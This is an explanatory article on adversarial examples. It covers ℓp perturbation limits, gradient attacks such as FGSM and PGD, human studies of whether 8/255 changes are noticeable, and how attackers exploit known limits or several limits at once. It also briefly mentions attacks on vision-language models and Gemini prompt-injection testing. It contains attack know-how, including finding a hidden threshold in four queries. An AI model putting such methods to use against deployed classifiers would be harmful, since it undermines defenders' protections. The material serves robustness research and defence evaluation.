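# Adversarial attacks that adapt to a defender's known limits on noticeable change

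## Limits on how far an input may be changed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the most studied kind, the change is so slight that a person looking at the input notices nothing wrong. Most of the research concerns images, but attackers can alter sound recordings, text and computer programs in the same way. Defenders have to define "slight", and they usually do so by setting a maximum distance between the altered input and the original. Researchers publish this limit in their papers, so it is safest to assume that a capable attacker knows it.

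*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), describes a photograph of a robin that an image classifier labelled correctly with 98.23% confidence. The researchers then changed the picture's brightness values, each by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People cannot see the change, but the classifier put the picture in a wrong category. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had shown the same effect a decade earlier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed a picture by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet switched its label from "panda" to "gibbon". A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints their picture with both labels.

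### Distance, limit and the attacker's problem

The original input is x, and the perturbation δ (delta) is the change the attacker makes, so the altered input is x' = x + δ. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and δ is a list of the same length. A distance d(x, x') measures the difference between x and x' as a single number, and the limit ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the defender's rule allows. The distance and the limit together form an imperceptibility criterion, a rule that decides whether a change counts as unnoticeable. Research on robustness needs some constraint of this sort because, as *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, the attacker could otherwise replace the image with any other image.

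The attacker's problem is then to choose δ so as to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer, and L for the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to y. *SPAT* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) also describes a second version, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that still produces a wrong answer. An attacker who already knows ε has little reason to minimise δ.

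Most papers measure distance with an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three that dominate work on images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change. For a three-pixel grey image and a perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0), ℓ∞ is 4, ℓ2 is 5 and ℓ0 is 2. Carlini and Wagner add that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they decline to say which is best.

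A limit that looks tiny in one norm can look large in another. Image classifiers often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If an attacker has an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 8 brightness steps out of 255, and uses all of it on every value, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its ℓ0 norm, counted in pixels, is 50,176, which is every pixel in the picture. Turning a patch of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white changes 147 values by 1 each, which gives a similar ℓ2 norm of √147, or about 12.1. An ℓ2 limit of 12.2 therefore allows both the faint change across the whole picture and the white square, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the faint change.

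Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain how a change of 8 brightness steps can affect a classifier. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For the picture above, with an average weight of 0.01, the total shifts by about 47, although no value moves by more than 8 steps. In larger images, the shift in the total is greater even though the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays the same. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

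The argument gave them a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each input value, and the sign of an entry tells whether a small increase in that value would raise the loss or lower it. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust training, takes many smaller steps instead:

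x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

In this formula, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it.

One pixel value is enough to follow the procedure by hand. Let its original value be 120 and the limit 8, so that the allowed range runs from 112 to 128. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the range, say 123. Let the step size be 4, and suppose that a higher value raises the loss. One step takes the pixel to 127 and the next to 131. That is 11 away from 120, so the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient stays the same, the value will sit at 128 for the rest of the attack; if the sign flips, the next step brings it down to 124. All the other values in the picture go through the same step at the same time. (Under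 an ℓ2 limit the projection works on the whole perturbation at once and shrinks it until its length is ε.)

The limit affects this calculation only in the projection, which requires the number 120. The attacker knows that number because they started from the original picture.

### Three uses of the same number

Papers on adversarial examples use ε for the limit an attacker is assumed to obey, the radius within which a proof holds, and the threshold in a test that an input must pass. The same value, such as 8/255, may have any of these meanings, so they are easy to confuse.

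The limit is an assumption in the threat model, which states the conditions under which a defence is supposed to work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that has no stated conditions. They also hold critics to it. If the designers of a defence claim that it withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, a critic must stay below 1.5 to break the claim. A successful attack under some other measure may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not break the claim. This convention is sensible for researchers, but attackers outside the research community have no obligation to follow it.

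A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a given radius of a point, and the limit on change serves as that radius. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explain how a defender can use a certificate without seeing the original input x. The defender draws the region around the received input x'. If the attacker moved the input by no more than the radius, x lies in that region, so the classifier gives x' the same answer as it would have given x. For some distance measures, the distance from x to x' differs from the distance from x' to x, and the defender has to reverse the attacker's move. For example, if the attacker inserts words into a text, the region must contain the versions with words deleted. If the attacker moved the input farther than the radius, the proof is still correct, but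 it doesn't apply to x, which lies outside the region.

A test compares x' with x and rejects the input if the distance is greater than ε, as happens in competitions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers collected their own images, ran every submitted attack on them and gave the results to every submitted defence, so they had both versions of every picture and could measure the difference. For contests of this kind, *CAAD 2018* (2018) records an ℓ∞ limit of between 4 and 16 brightness steps, which the organisers chose at test time and passed to the competing programs.

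### The missing original

A deployed classifier receives only x', not the original. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example skips the projection and leaves the pixel at 131. If the original value was 120, the change breaks the limit of 8. If it was 125, the change is within the limit, and if it was 131, there was no change. The defender sees 131 in all three cases. The same problem applies to the whole image, because every x' has at least one possible original within ε, namely x' itself. A limit on distance from the original therefore cannot work as a filter on incoming inputs, and a defender who relies on one is depending on attackers to observe it voluntarily.

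Some checks work on x' alone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the values of an 8-bit image have to stay between 0 and 255, which attacks ensure by clipping. Software can enforce that range on any file, but it is a weak requirement that every ordinary picture meets. A more ambitious check of this kind is a detector that scores how suspicious each input is, with a threshold on the score instead of a limit on distance.

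The original image is available in only a few settings. Researchers who evaluate a defence start from known test images and can discard any attack that exceeds the limit. A defender who trains a model on adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues did, creates the perturbations from the training images and so knows their exact size. Neither case involves a stranger's input. If a defender has a trusted copy of the image a stranger sends, the obvious course is to classify that copy and ignore what was sent.

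*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade an automated system that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The defender has the original, but the pirate's viewers will tolerate cropping, a thick border or a recording filmed off a television screen, all of which are far from the broadcast in any ℓp norm. A system that flagged only streams within a small distance of the broadcast would miss these copies.

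Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, offer a way to describe what a defender without the original input can do. They borrow the distinguisher from cryptography, a function D that takes a single input and tries to output 1 if the input is adversarial and 0 if it is benign. They call an attack indistinguishable when D outputs 1 equally often on adversarial and benign inputs. If a reviewer flags 65% of altered pictures and 5% of ordinary ones, the gap is 0.60, and the attacker wants it to be zero. For images, they want a "human-like" distinguisher, whose abilities match those of a person or a real system, and they treat ℓp norms and other similarity measures as approximations of it. However, a defender without the original cannot use a norm to measure how far an input has been changed, because that requires both versions, whereas D needs only the input being judged.

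### What it means to notice

A change may go unnoticed by someone who has both versions side by side, or only by someone who sees the altered version alone and has no reason for suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by this difference. For an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives a starting image and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. For a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker may change the starting image visibly, provided that the content survives. A *non-suspicious input* has no starting image, and the attacker may produce anything that would look real to a person. In their example, a group of people banned from a building try to get one member past face-recognition cameras and human guards. The guards do not know the banned faces, so they will accept any disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face, however different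 it is from the wearer's own. The two remaining categories are looser and cover inputs that only have to carry a certain content, such as the advertisement in a spam email, and inputs under no constraint.

Standard research practice comes closest to the indistinguishable perturbation. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need such a perturbation and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps attackers because it makes an attack easier to deny and harder to discover quickly, but an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In 2024, Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged that the complaint about abstract scenarios still partly held, though they saw a shift toward attacks with fewer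 restrictions and less knowledge of the model.

Carlini and colleagues defend the narrow rules on other grounds. They concede that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but think a model that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. That seems right for an attacker who can set pixel values directly, for example by uploading a file, but less certain for one who has to work through a camera. Even where the claim holds, it shows only that a good defence should resist small ℓp perturbations, not that resisting them is enough.

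Changes within the limit are thus sometimes noticed and sometimes not, and the same is true of changes that exceed it. The table uses the stricter sense of noticing, in which the viewer can compare the original with the changed version.

| | People notice nothing | People notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the limit** | The robin, with no value changed by more than 4 steps, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8 | A white square of 7 by 7 pixels on a black background, under an ℓ2 limit of 12.2 |
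| **Outside the limit** | The whole picture moved sideways by one pixel | A large sticker across a road sign |

Defences built on a limit are meant for the top left cell. The bottom left is the most useful one for an attacker who knows the limit, because people don't notice these changes and neither the defender's assumption nor the defender's proof covers them. The one-pixel shift comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who observe that it looks subtle but is, for most images, large in every ℓp norm. Choosing a different ε would not empty the bottom left and top right cells. A limit large enough to include the shift would also include many changes that anyone can see, and one small enough to exclude the white square would also exclude many that nobody can. Using an idealised "true perceptual distance", Swain and colleagues add that the threshold at which people stop judging two inputs to be similar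 may vary from one input to the next, whereas a defender normally fixes one ε for a whole collection.

The table does not show whether the correct answer has changed. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that it has not. According to Carlini and colleagues, limits are kept small because small changes are assumed to leave the true class unchanged. In practice, the source of the correct answer, which theorists call a label oracle, is agreement among human judges. Neither the distance between the original and changed inputs nor whether the judges noticed a change determines their answer. People notice the sticker and still read the road sign correctly. But if a few added strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that now outputs "8" is correct, and Swain and colleagues call such an adversarial example invalid. A classifier certified to keep the same output under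 changes that large would still output "3", which would be wrong.

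## How numerical limits compare with what people notice

Only experiments with people can show whether a change within the limit goes unnoticed. Perception researchers have run such experiments for more than a century. Studies with adversarial images are rarer and mostly small, but they cover the limits that robustness papers use most.

### Thresholds in perception research

To measure what people notice, an experimenter shows them changes of different sizes and records how often they report each one. The rate rises gradually with size, so changes don't suddenly become visible at a particular size. A detection threshold is a size the researcher chooses, such as the one people report half the time. Suppose people report a change of 4 brightness steps in 20% of trials, 6 steps in 50% and 10 steps in 90%. The threshold is then 6 steps, although people still notice the 4-step change in one trial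 out of five.

How much change people notice depends on the circumstances, so a threshold is incomplete without a description of them. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) defines the just noticeable difference as the smallest change that people can perceive or, equivalently, the largest distortion that they miss under a given viewing condition. People notice more on a large, bright screen than on a phone, and more in a minute than in a glance. They also notice more when they know what to look for or can compare the picture with the original.

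Whether people notice a change also depends on the picture. In the generalised form of Weber's law, a classical approximation, the just noticeable difference is kX + ΔXs, where X is the strength of the signal, k is a constant for the type of stimulus, and ΔXs is a small term that matters when the signal is weak. With made-up values of k = 0.05 and ΔXs = 1, the just noticeable difference is 3 for a signal of 40 and 11 for a signal of 200. A fixed limit of 8 would therefore allow noticeable changes to the weak signal and rule out some unnoticeable changes to the strong one.

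Texture and colour also affect how easily people notice a change, but an ℓ∞ limit allows the same maximum change at every pixel. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which covers hiding marks in images, notes that people see changes more easily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. Its method therefore estimates the just noticeable difference at every pixel and allows larger changes where the estimate is higher.

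### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a viewer has to say whether each picture has been altered. A "yes" to an altered picture is a hit, and a "yes" to an unaltered one is a false alarm. In signal detection theory, as *Beyond detection rate* describes it, each picture gives the viewer a randomly varying amount of evidence, and the viewer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a personal criterion. A cautious viewer sets a higher criterion than a suspicious one, and so has fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

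The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") separates what viewers can see from how readily they say "yes". Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

H is the hit rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A viewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. A viewer with a d′ of 2 and no preference for either answer is right about 84% of the time.

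Suppose reviewer A flags 65% of altered pictures and 5% of ordinary ones, which gives a d′ of 0.385 − (−1.645), or 2.03. Reviewer B also flags 65% of altered pictures but flags 60% of ordinary ones, so B's d′ is 0.385 − 0.253, or 0.13. B can barely tell altered pictures from ordinary ones, despite having the same hit rate as A. Reviewer C flags only 27% of altered pictures and 0.5% of ordinary ones, for a d′ of −0.613 − (−2.576), or 1.96, nearly the same as A's. A paper that reported only C's hit rate could claim that 73% of its attacks escape human notice, even though C sees the changes about as well as A does and is just more reluctant to flag pictures.

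This reluctance is common. Nartker and colleagues asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial an unexpected red line appeared off to the side. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers asked them which side the line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, 71% of participants who were shown an extra object reported noticing it, while 7.3% of those shown no extra object also reported noticing one. Together, these rates showed a bias towards answering "no". A person who reports noticing nothing may therefore still have perceived something. Changes can also affect people who would dismiss them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that slight adversarial changes influence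 human judgements as well as those of neural networks.

### Does a small distance mean a similar picture?

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) distinguished two ways a numerical limit can match what people notice. A limit is *necessary* for similarity if every picture that looks similar to the original lies within it, and *sufficient* if every picture within it looks similar to the original.

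A small ℓp distance is not necessary, as the one-pixel shift showed, and Sharif and colleagues cite slight rotations with the same effect.

To test sufficiency, they recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered only to fool a classifier. A third saw images that were a similar distance from the originals but were meant to mislead people as well. For handwritten digits, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For colour photographs, a program altered the images to lower their score on the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

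| Distance from the original | Participants | Unaltered images | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: just under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 (photographs) | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 (photographs) | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Distance alone does not determine how similar two pictures look. With the same ℓ∞ limit, people recognised 79% of the images in one group and 36% in the other. But the limits tested were loose by current standards. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual 8, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is about 28 steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, and they stress that their results do not mean earlier adversarial examples are visible. An attack may produce faint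 changes because of how it works, even if its limit allows more visible ones.

Labels are also an imprecise measure of what people notice. If two groups label a picture and its altered version differently, the change is visible, but if their labels match, the group shown the altered version may have seen the noise and still recognised what the picture showed.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) directly measured how large a change had to be for people to notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to make a change stronger or weaker. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could view again at any time. The researchers recruited 68 people and excluded phones because of their small screens. In some trials, the picture abruptly became very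 noisy at a known point, and the researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped close to that point every time.

People stopped at different ℓ∞ values for different kinds of change to a picture, so the ℓ∞ norm does not match perception. On the cat picture, they stopped at a median of 35 steps when the change filled a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, and at 12 steps when it filled a square of 101 by 101 pixels. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms failed similar tests.

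A further comparison ruled out all the other ℓp norms. If a change moves s values by the same amount a, its ℓp norm is a × s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s and a have equal norms for every p. Sen and colleagues altered the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture. People noticed the change at a median of 62 steps when the pixels were scattered at random, but at a median of 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for that difference, because the norm does not depend on where the pixels are.

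The same data roughly show when adversarial noise becomes visible. On the panda, people stopped at a median ℓ1 norm of 1,068,581 for noise from the fast gradient sign method, an average of about 4 steps for each of the picture's 268,203 values. On the macaw, noise from projected gradient descent became noticeable at a root-mean-square size of about 2 steps, while a uniform shift of every value towards mid-grey took about 8.5. These figures come from three pictures and from people who could flip back to the original. Someone inspecting a picture that closely would probably see an attack that uses the full 8 steps.

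None of the alternatives that Sen and colleagues tried, including SSIM and distances computed inside a neural network, fitted the human data either. The rarely used ℓ3 norm came closest. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 observers viewed sets of up to 20 images and picked the five most like a source image. Their choices were consistent from person to person, but differed from the ℓ1 ranking by more than one image on average. This suggests that people share a stable sense of similarity that a better measure could capture.

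### How often people catch 8/255 and 16/255

A reviewer usually sees one picture and has to decide whether something is wrong with it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested 330 people on this task. Each participant judged 50 images made from ten bird photographs, with each photograph shown once unaltered and once altered at each of four ℓ∞ limits (1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255). Participants first saw one example of a strong perturbation and one of a weak perturbation.

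People almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified more than half of the altered pictures at a limit of 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack, and that defenders should worry more about smaller limits.

The false alarm rate appears on a chart but not as a number, so d′ can't be calculated exactly. With 80% hits, d′ would be about 2.1 if people flagged 10% of the unaltered pictures, and still 1.1 if they flagged 40%. The true rate is probably low, because people rarely flagged a change of 1 step and are unlikely to have flagged unaltered pictures much more often. Detection was easier in the study than it would be in ordinary life, because participants had seen what the noise looks like, knew that some of the pictures contained it, and saw each bird several times, once unaltered.

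A study of newer attacks found much lower rates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. People were shown 50 images, half of them altered, and asked to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images with a limit of 16/255, and 27.4% with a limit of 8/255. Zhao and colleagues stress that people missed 58% at the higher limit even though they knew to look for perturbations.

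They also report how often people recognised the clean images, and this changes the picture. The rate was 98% in the test at 16/255 and 93.1% in the test at 8/255, so the false alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%. Applying the formula to these averages gives:

| Limit | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

These participants were like Reviewer C. They seldom said "perturbed", but at 16/255 they were nearly always right when they did. Under the standard model, people with a d′ of 1.85 and no preference for either answer would catch about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flag 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255 they would catch about 67% and wrongly flag 33%. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rates averaged over ten groups of users, but they still show that 16/255 is well within what people can see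 and that 8/255 is harder to see but not invisible. If real reviewers are also reluctant to say "perturbed", the observed 42% is the figure that matters to an attacker, but only until the employer tells the reviewers to be stricter.

The kind of attack matters as much as the limit. In another test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images from four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. Images with the same limit can therefore differ greatly in how suspicious they look. These percentages are not detection rates, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick half of them.

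*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports results that fall between those of the two studies. It describes noise that people can add to their own photographs to stop others from training an image generator on them. Participants in its user study gave the right answer 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's participants caught most altered pictures at 4/255. Both results can be correct because the studies used different images, attacks and instructions. Together they show that no single value, including 8/255, marks the border of visibility for all pictures and all attacks.

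### Where the customary values come from

Researchers have often set limits by looking at their own pictures. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) printed the same perturbation at increasing strengths and judged by eye where it became visible. For one type of attack, it settled on an ℓ∞ norm of 100, more than ten times today's usual limit. That attack's perturbations were presumably faint over most of the picture, with a few large peaks, and the ℓ∞ norm measures only the highest peak.

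Some papers took their numerical limits from earlier ones. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, measured change with an ℓp norm. Half of these 27 used the norm because other papers did, a fifth relied on an unsupported assumption that it matched human perception, and the rest gave no reason. Sharif and colleagues looked for a published ℓ2 limit below which people notice no change and found none, so they chose 6 and checked it against their results.

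The value 8/255 has a similar history. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, call it the well-established standard for an imperceptible attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They cite two papers on attacks and the robustness of models, neither of which is a study of perception. The value 16/255 matches the upper end of the range in the contests that began in 2017, and Zhao and colleagues use it with images from the first of those contests. It is harder to establish who first chose either number and why. They look like round numbers that researchers found convenient. Both numerators are powers of two, like the 4, 32 and 64 often used with them in experiments, and thresholds measured on people would be unlikely to fall on powers of two so regularly.

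Kamal and colleagues study scanned ballots with a small bubble next to each candidate's name. Their attacker prints faint noise in an empty bubble so that a classifier counts it as filled. They had no standard limits to borrow for such images, so they made examples at six strengths for each of six attacks and showed them to six experts on election security, who chose the "imperceptible" level for each attack by majority vote. The experts chose 16/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2, 20 for ℓ1 and a single pixel for ℓ0.

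This procedure is more relevant than most because the experts judged printed examples of the actual object. It is still a weak measurement, because six people voted on a short list of strengths, which produces one accepted value instead of a curve with hits and false alarms. Experts may also see things differently from voters, who can compare a bubble with others on the same sheet. The limits are also inconsistent with each other. A perturbation of 16/255 on every pixel of a 2,000-pixel bubble image has an ℓ1 norm of about 125, six times the ℓ1 limit that the same panel approved. The experts were presumably reacting to the pattern of each attack, which the norms do not describe.

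Some researchers use formulas instead of human judges to decide whether a change is visible. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats changes of 2/255 as invisible because they pass two cut-offs from an earlier study: an SSIM above 0.985 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels. The ratio is 20 × log10(255/r), where r is the root-mean-square change in brightness steps, so 40 decibels corresponds to an r of 2.55. An attack that changes every value by 2 steps has a ratio of 42 decibels, which passes the second cut-off. The ratio falls to 36 decibels at 4 steps and 30 at 8 steps, so by this standard an attack that uses the full customary 8/255 is visible.

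r is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, so it has the same weaknesses as that norm. SSIM, which scores how similar two images are, has weaknesses of its own. When Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's, the two pictures had an SSIM of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between the original and a copy with added noise.

*RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports SSIM and a learned measure of similarity (LPIPS) at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, but avoids describing any of the perturbations as imperceptible. According to the paper, a good score on either measure supports a claim of low distortion but not a claim about what people can see.

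### Convention or claim about people

ℓp limits have practical advantages that a measure based on human vision would struggle to match. A computer can check them in an instant, and an attack can return to the allowed region with a simple projection. Two laboratories that both use 8/255 can compare their defences without recruiting anyone. Human studies are slow by comparison: Sharif and colleagues limited their digits to 75 images because someone had to edit each one by hand. There is also no agreed replacement. Sen and colleagues say openly that they cannot name the correct measure, because modelling human vision is itself an unsolved problem.

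Sen and colleagues describe two errors that can follow when researchers treat the numerical limit as a measure of what people notice. An attacker may send pictures that a human inspector catches at once, and a defender may overlook changes that exceed the limit but go unnoticed, such as the one-pixel shift. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a change with a small norm can still be important, such as the loss of a few key edges in an image.

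The defender's error is more serious than the attacker's, because an attacker can look at the picture before sending it, while a defender rarely sees what the attacker discarded. On balance, the evidence supports keeping ℓp limits as a common measure and dropping the word "imperceptible" unless someone has tested the particular attack on people, using both altered and unaltered pictures.

Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each image, though they note that setting these at scale would require either an automated method or a person to judge every picture. An easier improvement is to report results at several limits, as Redgrave and Czajka did for a network they trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The network classified 76% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, 66% at 4/255 and 46% at 8/255. A defender who has measured what size of change their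 reviewers miss can look up the accuracy at that size, instead of relying on the figure for 8/255 alone.

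## What an attacker gains by knowing the limit

An attacker who has to guess the limit will sometimes make a change so large that a test rejects it, and sometimes one so small that the classifier still gives the right answer. A defender may therefore want to keep the limit secret, but security researchers assume that attackers know it. This assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the whole system, as long as the key, a small piece of information that users can change at will, remained secret. Relying on the enemy's ignorance of the system itself is called security through obscurity.

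Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning and set two conditions for anything a defender wants to hide. The defender must be able to replace the secret quickly if it leaks, and attackers must be unable to extract it by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers that the defender always adds to a classifier's output is a poor secret, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the list by subtraction. Random numbers that the defender draws afresh for every input are acceptable, provided the analysis assumes that attackers know how likely each value is.

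Limits on change make poor secrets because they are either hard to replace or easy to find. If a defender has trained a model to withstand changes of up to ε, changing ε means retraining the model. An alarm threshold is easy to replace but also easy to find. Suppose a test rejects any change above some whole number of brightness steps from 1 to 16. An attacker who always tries a change in the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities with each submission, so four submissions are enough to find the threshold.

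For these reasons, researchers test defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified, by an attacker who can use anything known about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attack that ignores the defence is useful only as a sanity check, and an adaptive attack that does no better is probably badly designed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Google's language models.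 It tests defences against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, using attackers who know the defence, with the stated aim of avoiding security through obscurity.

### Using the whole limit or as little as possible

An attacker can raise the loss as far as the limit, ε, allows, or look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Carlini and colleagues base a measure of robustness on each aim. The first is the worst loss within the limit, averaged over all inputs, and the second is the average size of the smallest successful change. Only the first measure depends on ε.

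The smallest change that fools the classifier on each picture also determines the highest success rate an attack can reach at any limit. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, 40 need a change of at most 2 steps, another 30 need up to 4, another 25 need up to 8, and the last 5 need more. The highest possible success rate is then 0.40 at a limit of 2 steps, 0.70 at 4 and 0.95 at 8.

An attacker who stops at the smallest successful change leaves the picture at the boundary between two answers, where slight compression or resizing may restore the correct one. An attacker who knows the limit can add a safety margin. If a picture needs 3 steps and the limit is 8, the attacker can use the other 5 to make the wrong answer more secure. The margin matters most when the attacker cannot check the result, for example because they built the attack on a similar model of their own. An attacker who can check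 has less need to know the limit, as the worked example below shows.

### Meeting several limits at once

Defenders can also impose more than one criterion, in the hope that a change that satisfies one will violate another. For instance, they can limit both the total change to a picture and the change to any single value. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much a cap on single values hinders an attacker who knows about it. They studied attacks with a limited ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. These attacks tend to make a few large changes.

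The method extends the projection used in projected gradient descent so that every iteration ends inside both limits. Suppose an attack proposes changing four values by 10, 6, 3 and 1 steps, under a total limit of 10 and a cap of 5 per value. The projection subtracts the same amount from every change, sets negative results to zero and cuts anything above 5 down to 5. Subtracting 2 gives changes of 5, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. An attacker who learns about the cap only after finishing would project onto the total limit alone, which gives 7, 3, 0 and 0. Cutting the 7 down to 5 then leaves a total of 8, so 2 steps of the limit go unused.

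Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks on six combinations of ordinary model and image collection. With caps of at most 32/255 on the change to any value in an image, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success, while their largest changes shrank by a median of 80%. One attack on a classifier of ordinary photographs succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. The protection from a cap varied more among models that had undergone adversarial training, in which the defender trains on altered images.

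Attacks that searched within both limits succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than attacks that cut down a finished perturbation. This gap is a rough measure of the value of knowing the cap in advance, although an attacker who learned of the cap late could run the search again.

Projection is quick for ℓp norms, but no such shortcut exists for SSIM, the structural similarity index, so Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use a penalty instead. Their method blends the results of ten existing attacks and adjusts the blend to make this total as small as possible:

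1.3 × (probability of the correct answer) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM).

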